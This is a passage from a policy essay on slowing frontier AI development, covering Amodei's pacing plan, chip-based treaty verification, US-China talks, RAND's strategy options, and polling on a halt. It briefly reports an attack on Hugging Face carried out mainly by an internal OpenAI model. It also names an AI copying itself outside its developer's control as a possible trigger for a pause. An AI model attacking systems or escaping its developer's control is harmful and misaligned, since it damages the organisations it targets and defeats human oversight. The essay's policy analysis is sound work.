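Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was far too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. He also objected that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to the end of humanity. Thezvi replies that this vagueness was deliberate, because it let people with very different fears support the same preparations. That is a good defence of the letter as a first step, but the signatories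 may disagree as soon as someone proposes to use the tools.

One of the OpenAI signatories, Dean Ball, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. He thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and that other countries could join later.

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Amodei concluded that it was time to slow down. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He does not want them to stop training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

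His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training as well as afterwards.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

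Anthropic took the first step by itself. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* on the day the essay appeared, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. The White House Accord later that month also called for outside auditors or evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) discussed principles for legislation and what Anthropic had done voluntarily towards them. Amodei argued that the danger depends heavily on how people build AI, so developers do not face a fixed chance of disaster.

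Evaluators can tell outsiders how fast a company is moving, but they don't slow it down. The second step is supposed to do that, but it is legally risky because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei admits that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. A government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. That would also partly answer Karpf (2026), who objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

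His suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because some forms of pacing would protect the leader. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, and both agree to improve at half their present speed. B now needs 12 months to reach A's current level, so A's lead in time doubles. Suppose instead that they agree on a capability ceiling that A has already reached. B then catches up in six months. A company that wanted pacing only for safety should be willing to discuss a ceiling as well as a limit on speed.

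The same problem arises between countries. China would have good reason to reject a limit on the pace of development that kept it behind, while the United States would have reason to fear a cap that let China catch up. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China during the slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Supporters of the plan can reply that chip controls give China a reason to negotiate. But unless the United States were willing to relax them in return for a Chinese commitment, China would gain little from an agreement except safety.

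Elon Musk endorsed a weaker form of the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thinks research is unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which was carried out mainly by a model that OpenAI used only internally.

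### What inspectors can check

Even a country that would gain a lot from a mutual slowdown may refuse one if it cannot tell whether its rival is cheating. Chips are the easiest thing to check because few companies make them, they are expensive, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory. Scher and colleagues propose finding older chips by combining sales records, electricity use, inspections and reports from whistleblowers.

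Finding nearly all the chips may not be enough, because the few that are missed could still support a large training run. Suppose the world has ten million H100s and inspectors overlook one in 10,000. The 1,000 missing chips, working at half their full speed, could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in under two weeks. They would use little more than a megawatt, which a factory could easily hide. A run of 10^26 operations would take them more than three years. A low limit on the size of training runs therefore leaves a wider margin of safety than a high one, but is much harder to enforce.

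Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would first distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. This is getting harder because developers now train models partly by having them produce many answers and reinforcing the good ones, so much of training resembles inference. For now, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines. Engineers hope to build tamper-resistant checks into the chips, but these are at an early stage, and owners could refuse to install them on chips that nobody had located.

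Pacing requires a still finer distinction, between agents that improve their developer's next model and agents that do other work, such as writing software for a bank. Both use chips in much the same way, so someone has to look at the work to tell them apart, as Amodei's embedded evaluators could. But an American company would be very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors that kind of access, since they could learn its methods, and a Chinese company would have the same worry about American inspectors. Evaluators from a neutral country might help if both governments trusted them.

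Ideas are the hardest thing to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), another MIRI paper, starts from the problem that if governments control only compute, better data and algorithms will still improve AI. The treaty's drafters rely on an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third every year. At that rate, a fixed limit soon loses much of its meaning:

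| Years after the treaty | Operations needed to match a 10^24 run today | Operations needed today to match a new 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

After just over four years, a developer could use 10^22 operations to train a model that is forbidden today, and would not need anyone's approval. After five years, a run at the upper limit would be equivalent to more than 10^26 operations today, the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would apply.

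Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), proposes an international agency that would receive reports directly from the hardware and could lower the limit as algorithms improved. This would work for a while, but if the agency lowered the limit on unmonitored chips at the same rate, a limit of 16 chips would fall below two after two years. The agency would soon have to inspect small businesses, and eventually home computers.

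Scher and colleagues therefore consider restrictions on research unavoidable, though they dislike them. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, training the forbidden model with 10^22 operations would become possible after 11 years rather than four. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Neither measure would reliably catch a few people working on paper, and a single invention can greatly reduce the computation needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

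A treaty that relies mainly on counting chips could probably delay superintelligence by a few years. Governments might accept that if they expected alignment researchers to use the time well. They should not expect the treaty to hold for decades unless the restrictions on research also worked.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Reuters. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using "super intelligence" in its new sense of AI in general, and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November.

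An incident channel would be useful even if neither country ever slowed down. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. But such a channel is a form of preparedness and requires neither inspections nor limits on development. Trump had rejected a slowdown earlier that month.

The United States and China have reached one related agreement. In November 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) treats this as a modest foundation for further restraint. Both governments also want to avoid an accidental war and to keep terrorists from using AI to make weapons, and neither can manage these dangers alone. The nuclear agreement was relatively easy to reach, however, because each side gave up something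 it hardly wanted and the agreement included no way to check compliance. It is a good precedent for further talks about AI, but it gives little reason to expect either government to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

The most useful next step would be a joint technical project, such as testing whether inspectors can tell training from inference on a set of chips that the two countries own jointly. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, and both would learn whether a stricter agreement was possible.

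### RAND's case for keeping options open

Each of these policies depends on facts that nobody knows yet. Jim Mitre of RAND points out in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a crash programme makes sense if the only aim is an American lead, but it might provoke China to race. A moratorium addresses the risk of AI escaping control, but it might let China get ahead. He warns against choosing a strategy to solve a single problem.

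RAND developed this thought into a strategy called Freedom of Action, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). It compares seven strategies, each of which would make sense only under certain conditions. Some of the conditions in this table come from RAND's list of uncertainties, and others follow from what the strategies involve.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | What would have to be true |
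|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead in AI and suppress other countries' programmes | A decisive advantage is possible, and the United States can keep it |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with China and others, sharing compute and control | Rivals can share power, and people can live safely with the result |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, test independently, release in stages and get ready to recover from accidents | People and advanced AI can coexist, and the worst dangers are not too close |
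| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds | States can cooperate to restrain themselves |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | It can suppress programmes abroad |
| Continuity of society | Build self-sufficient settlements protected against AI | Prevention has failed and coexistence is impossible, but some people can survive |
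| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe | Restricting AI is more dangerous than developing it |

RAND reduces the disagreement to five unknowns: how close the danger is, whether humans and AI can coexist, whether states can restrain themselves, whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. A government that was sure of the answers could choose its policy accordingly. If the danger were close and restraint possible, for instance, it should seek a moratorium.

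Since nobody is sure, RAND wants the United States to invest in things that would be useful under several of the strategies. There are four lines of investment:

- AI safety, tools that preserve people's ability to make decisions, and preparation for the disruption that AI will cause;
- the means to see what developers are doing at home and abroad, to verify possible agreements and to regulate the technology;
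- national security agencies that can use AI and respond to it;
- better information for decision-makers, wider use of beneficial AI, public understanding and emergency plans.

Funding for verification would pay for exactly what the employees' letter requested. If the verification work succeeded, it would also help answer one of the five unknowns, because states are more likely to restrain themselves when they can check on each other.

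RAND's goals have also changed. A year earlier, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compared six strategies, mainly to help the United States turn an industrial revolution into growth and national power. The new strategy also aims to ensure "humanity's survival with agency". Both recommend starting with steps the country is unlikely to regret.

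### Does waiting to choose favour the race?

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (2026) warns that committing too early or too late would close off options. The danger of committing too late is easy to underestimate, because companies keep building while the government deliberates. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. If the government refuses to choose a strategy in these circumstances, it in effect continues to accelerate.

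Some options, such as a moratorium, also become harder to enforce each year, because companies install more chips in more places and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a cheat would need to hide. A moratorium would be difficult now, and it may be impossible by the time everybody agrees that it is necessary.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that verification tools will take three years to build, and that each year there is a 20% chance that developers create a system dangerous enough to need them. Building the tools without slowing down is much better than doing nothing, but in this example it leaves a chance of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, that the system comes first. If moderate pacing halved the yearly chance to 10%, that figure would fall to about 27%.

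Defenders of RAND's approach can reply that a government must build the means to verify a treaty before it has a real option of choosing one, and that an early American halt, if it failed, might discredit the idea for years. These are good reasons not to stop immediately, but they don't justify putting off a decision about what would warrant stopping. The government could announce, for example, that it will require a pause if an AI system copies itself outside its developer's control, or if independent evaluators can no longer follow how a company's models are improving one another. Without such commitments, officials can always find a reason to delay a pause.

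Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of surviving the AI race also aims to preserve the choices of future leaders, and it faces the same objection. Stronger hospitals and power grids would give those leaders more choices after many kinds of accident, but few after a permanent loss of control.

### Cures instead of superintelligence

A government could also change its goal. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in Townhall that American companies should "stop racing toward recursive self-improvement and start curing disease". He wants each frontier developer to use at least 75% of its compute to serve businesses, researchers and the public. He also wants the Genesis Mission, to which developers have committed $2.4 billion in compute, to aim to cure cancer before Trump's term ends.

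This plan needs nothing from China and would give the public something it wants, but its date is not credible. Cancer is many diseases, and a single drug often takes longer to get through trials in patients than the little more than two years left in Trump's term. Thayer believes computation is now the bottleneck in medical discovery. It may be one bottleneck, but more chips won't shorten the wait to find out whether a patient's tumour will return.

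The 75% rule has a different weakness. It limits the share of compute that goes to training, experiments and other development work, but not the amount. Thayer cites an estimate that developers use less than 40% of their compute to run models for some practical purpose, which leaves at least 60% for this other work. A developer that cut that share from 60% to 25% but built 2.4 times as much computing capacity would do as much of it as before. The rule would also have to define "serving". An AI system that does AI research is running a finished model, just like a chatbot that answers a patient, and a company could sell that research to another developer as an ordinary service. Embedded evaluators might notice this, but only if the rule required them to check what the work was for.

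Many supporters of a ban also want AI for specific purposes. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, quoted by Hardin, says that people want tools that help cure diseases or strengthen national security, and that companies mean something different when they talk about building superintelligence. Whether governments can have such tools without superintelligence depends on how general the tools need to be.

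Governments can fund improvements to some AI tools without bringing superintelligence much closer. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, learns from biological data and cannot write software or make plans. It could still help someone design a pathogen, so it would need protection against misuse.

Separation is much harder for an AI scientist that reads papers, forms hypotheses, writes code and designs experiments, because the same abilities would let it do AI research. Thayer's examples of what AI can do for people, such as solving famous problems in mathematics, come from unreleased systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies he wants to steer away from self-improvement. If curing cancer requires a much more capable general system, a programme to cure it would have to build that system.

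Researchers could connect existing general models to laboratory equipment, give them better medical data and train small models for particular diseases. Nobody knows how much this would achieve, but it is worth finding out before assuming that medicine needs superintelligence. A public programme could ask whether each project needs a more capable general model than anyone has now. If it doesn't, the government can fund it without speeding up the race to build one. If it does, officials should have to justify the project by the same standards as any other attempt to build such a model.

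Public money alone would not change what private developers are trying to build, because they spend far more than the government. But the government could stop adding to the pressure on them. It could pay for clinical trials, biological data and time on existing models, and make contracts and the use of federal land conditional on independent checks of how companies use AI to improve AI. Most of this would be worth doing even if China never agreed to slow down.

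## Who may impose the risk, and with whose consent

Whichever policy a government chooses, some of the danger will fall on people who had no part in the choice, many of them in other countries. So even if racing is the best choice for the United States, we can still ask what gives its government the right to impose the risk on everyone else.

### Duties to citizens and duties to everyone

The philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguished two kinds of reasons for acting. An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone. For example, everyone has a reason to reduce suffering because suffering is bad. An agent-relative reason depends on who you are, as when a mother has a reason to feed her own child that a stranger lacks. Nagel thought that both kinds are legitimate and that reasoning cannot remove the tension between them.

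Cibralic's RAND paper *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026) applies this distinction to American AI strategy. A president has a special duty to protect Americans, but also has the same reason as anyone else to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality.

An example with invented numbers shows how one country's interests can conflict with everyone else's. Suppose accelerating AI development would make Chinese domination of the United States 10 percentage points less likely, but would make a catastrophe that kills everyone one point more likely. Suppose also that Americans consider domination a fifth as bad as death. For each American, the benefit of acceleration is then equivalent to a two-point cut in the risk of death, which outweighs the one-point increase. A president who counted only the 340 million Americans would accelerate. But suppose the other 7.66 billion people gain nothing from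 an American victory and still bear the extra point of risk. The net benefit to Americans is equivalent to saving 3.4 million lives, and the harm to everyone else is equivalent to losing about 77 million. To justify accelerating, the president would have to value an American life more than 22 times as much as a foreign one.

Many foreigners would also suffer from a Chinese victory. If two billion of them had as much to lose as Americans do, the president would only have to value one American life as much as about 11 foreign ones, which is still a high ratio.

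Cibralic argues that leaders should treat catastrophic and irreversible risk as a limit on which strategies are permissible at all, rather than settle such cases by choosing a weight. A leader may favour his own citizens only within that limit. If one extra point of risk is too much to impose on the world, the president may not accelerate, however much Americans would gain. He could still put them first in other ways, such as repairing American networks before anyone else's. Ordinary morality limits favouritism in the same way, since a father may spend his own money on his children but may not destroy his neighbour's property for their benefit.

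The rule is harder to apply when every option is dangerous. Someone who thinks slowing down would lead to a permanent world dictatorship can call that outcome catastrophic and irreversible too. If both options break the limit, the president still has to compare them. The rule also needs a threshold, because no AI policy is free of risk. It is most useful when a government has a safer option that it would reject only for national advantage.

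### What consent could mean

People often impose small risks on each other without asking, as drivers do when they pass pedestrians. We accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from cars, and the law compensates victims. These reasons apply poorly to superintelligence. Half the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. A few companies would impose that risk, and nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction.

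Medicine has a stricter standard. A patient has to understand the risks of an operation and be free to refuse it. Requiring the same consent from all eight billion people would be too strict, because any one of them could stop superintelligence forever, even for people whose diseases it might cure.

A more realistic standard is consent through representatives. A legislature would hear the evidence in public, vote, and keep the power to change its mind. Keeping that power would be difficult, because the legislature could not undo its decision after a superintelligence had escaped. One remedy would be to require a new vote before each major step. Foreigners would still have no vote. Their governments could represent them in treaty talks, although many of those governments, including China's, were not freely elected.

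### Do most people want a halt?

The strongest claims about public opinion come from groups that want stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported a survey of 2,000 American adults, who first read a short description of the key terms. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and controllable and people who would never accept it.

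In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, described in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. That poll came almost three years before the attack on Hugging Face, so the later result is not simply a reaction to recent news.

Several polls followed the warnings and resignations of September 2026. Common Dreams reports that Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared ten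 days later.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI for now and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico, in The Blaze | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
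| Quinnipiac University Poll | Choose one of four options on the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Most Americans clearly want AI to develop more slowly, but it is less clear that most want it to stop. Data for Progress found majority support for a halt when people could only support or oppose a bill. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, fewer than a third chose stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, likewise found that very few wanted to stop AI completely.

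Voters' support for a ban on more powerful AI depends on the alternative they are offered. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63% preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation, which only 17% chose. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Most people therefore like standards best and no rules least, but a politician could claim that voters want a ban, or that they don't, by quoting only one of the two results.

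In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That probably overstates firm opinion, because people tend to agree with poll statements, and this one named no drawback. The institute also advocates a more cautious path for AI, and it recruited respondents from opt-in online panels.

### How China changes the answers

Reuters and Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Respondents chose safety by 73% to 23%. But hardly anyone opposes safety, and the question didn't mention what the country might have to give up for it.

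Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that Americans were split when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down AI development and potentially fall behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), from the Ukrainian site Irtafax, reports that almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

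Poll wording can also favour caution. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so respondents could choose caution because they worried about China.

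These polls used different samples and dates, so wording doesn't explain all of the variation. A better test would randomly split one sample in half and ask both halves the same question, with a sentence about China added for only one half.

CBS News found that most Americans want to slow AI down and also want the United States to develop it faster than China. They can have both if China slows down too, or if the United States has a large enough lead to give some of it up. Amodei's plan depends on the same two conditions. Many respondents may not have thought that far, but their answers are more consistent with an agreement with China than with an all-out race or a unilateral American halt.

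Americans also give competition with China less priority than human control of AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

### What the public can settle

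The public can decide what it wants from AI and how much danger it would accept to get it, but public opinion cannot establish how large the danger is or whether China would keep an agreement. In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A government can use that figure to gauge how frightened people are, but not to estimate the risk itself.

Many people seem willing to leave much of the decision to experts. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a close second. Respondents to a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) thought policy debates should focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values. But even if scientists agreed that a project had a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, they would have no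 special authority to say that this risk was acceptable. None of the poll questions above asked people to weigh a stated chance of catastrophe against a stated chance of losing to China.

Opinion outside the United States is even harder to judge. Politico's poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. The Romanian site Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that a majority in the countries surveyed wanted a pause, but its own figures range from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, so "about half" would be more accurate. In several of the countries, a majority found it acceptable for their country to fall behind if that made AI safer, but that doesn't show they would accept a risk that Washington or Beijing imposed on them. The six countries polled also have only about 8% of the world's people, and a poll of Chinese, Indians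 and Nigerians could give a very different answer.

### Who authorised the goal?

Congress has approved one of the four aims, general leadership in AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 made it a federal purpose to keep the United States ahead in AI research and to lead the world in trustworthy AI. Congress has never voted on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

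President Trump has pursued his AI policy mainly through executive orders. The Supreme Court case that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War is a useful guide to their authority. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Renaming AI and setting up the Super Intelligence Force needed little authority. Trump's authority for his campaign against state AI laws is more doubtful, because he began it a few months after the Senate rejected a moratorium on such laws. In the steel case, some of the justices counted it against Truman that Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power he wanted. The comparison is imperfect, because a vote by one chamber isn't a statute.

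Acceleration is the aim most likely to lead to superintelligence, and it requires the least presidential authority. American companies don't need a licence to build superintelligence, so the government can help just by leaving them alone. Opponents may therefore have no unlawful order to challenge in court, even if most voters disapprove and were never consulted.

Trump's supporters can answer that the public did have a say. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal Biden's main AI order, and Trump won. This gives him a fair claim to a mandate for deregulation, but a much weaker one for superintelligence, which hardly came up in the campaign.

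Representative Trahan objected that the Force lacked lasting statutory authority. The Sanders–Casar bill would raise the larger question directly. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would permanently ban developing superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a regulator has set safety rules, and tell the government to seek international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. If the bill came to a vote, even members who oppose a ban would have to take a public position.

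The November elections made such a vote more likely. From January 2027, Democrats will run the committees of both chambers, so they can question the Force's leaders under oath, schedule votes and refuse money for a state project. They would still need many Republican votes to pass a ban over Trump's veto.

A voter may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence, so the result does not show that voters oppose superintelligence. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties, including Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, had supported pauses on data centres. The Los Angeles Times also reports that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI.

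### Can talk of a race create one?

Consent also depends on what people believe the alternatives are. If voters hear that China will certainly build superintelligence, they may accept a risk they would otherwise refuse.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of talking about a race, which exist even if nobody is racing, from the dangers of an actual race and of someone winning it. Talk of a race makes safety rules look like handicaps and cooperation look naive, and it can persuade a rival to start racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project that could benefit every country.

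Ó hÉigeartaigh took up the subject again in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence in order to dominate the world, and that Americans who acted on the belief that it was might make it true.

The worked example in the section on models shows how this could happen. With the danger from a single racer at 15%, country A would hold back only if it was at least about 83% confident that country B would too. If A starts out 90% confident, and a year of alarming speeches lowers its confidence to 80%, A will race even though B has done nothing new. B, which might have held back, then does better by racing as well, which makes the speeches accurate.

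Something similar happened with missiles. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. By then it was already building missiles in large numbers, and the Soviet Union spent the next decade catching up.

The AI version is harder to prove. China's leaders pay attention to American speeches, but they probably care more about chip controls, which cause them difficulty. "Fiction" is also too strong a word for the situation in late 2026, since some Chinese developers openly want AGI or superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism still holds against the narrower claim that the Chinese state is already running a crash programme to build superintelligence, for which there is still little public evidence.

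### A profitable warning can still be true

Many of those who warn about China, including AI companies and politicians, benefit from being believed. Polls also show wide distrust of the companies. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters in which 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

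But a threat can be real even if somebody profits from it. British aircraft makers profited from warnings about German rearmament in the 1930s, and the warnings were right. Critics of the race have interests too, so if motives were enough to dismiss an argument, both sides' arguments would fail. A campaign group raises money by describing AI as deadly, and a company that is already ahead may gain from a slowdown.

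Bauschard, who is very critical of talk about an AI race, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he usefully asks anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to name the capability in question. Would it help an attacker or a defender? Does it work outside a benchmark, on a large scale, and against an opponent who takes countermeasures? Would it last beyond the next model release? By these tests, a Chinese model that moved up one place in a ranking would not be a serious threat, but a system that could break into American weapons and infrastructure faster than anyone could repair them would be.

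Before funding anything in the name of competition, Congress could ask the Super Intelligence Force the same questions. Some of the answers would have to stay secret, but members of the intelligence committees could hear them in private and tell their colleagues whether the threat was specific enough to vote on.
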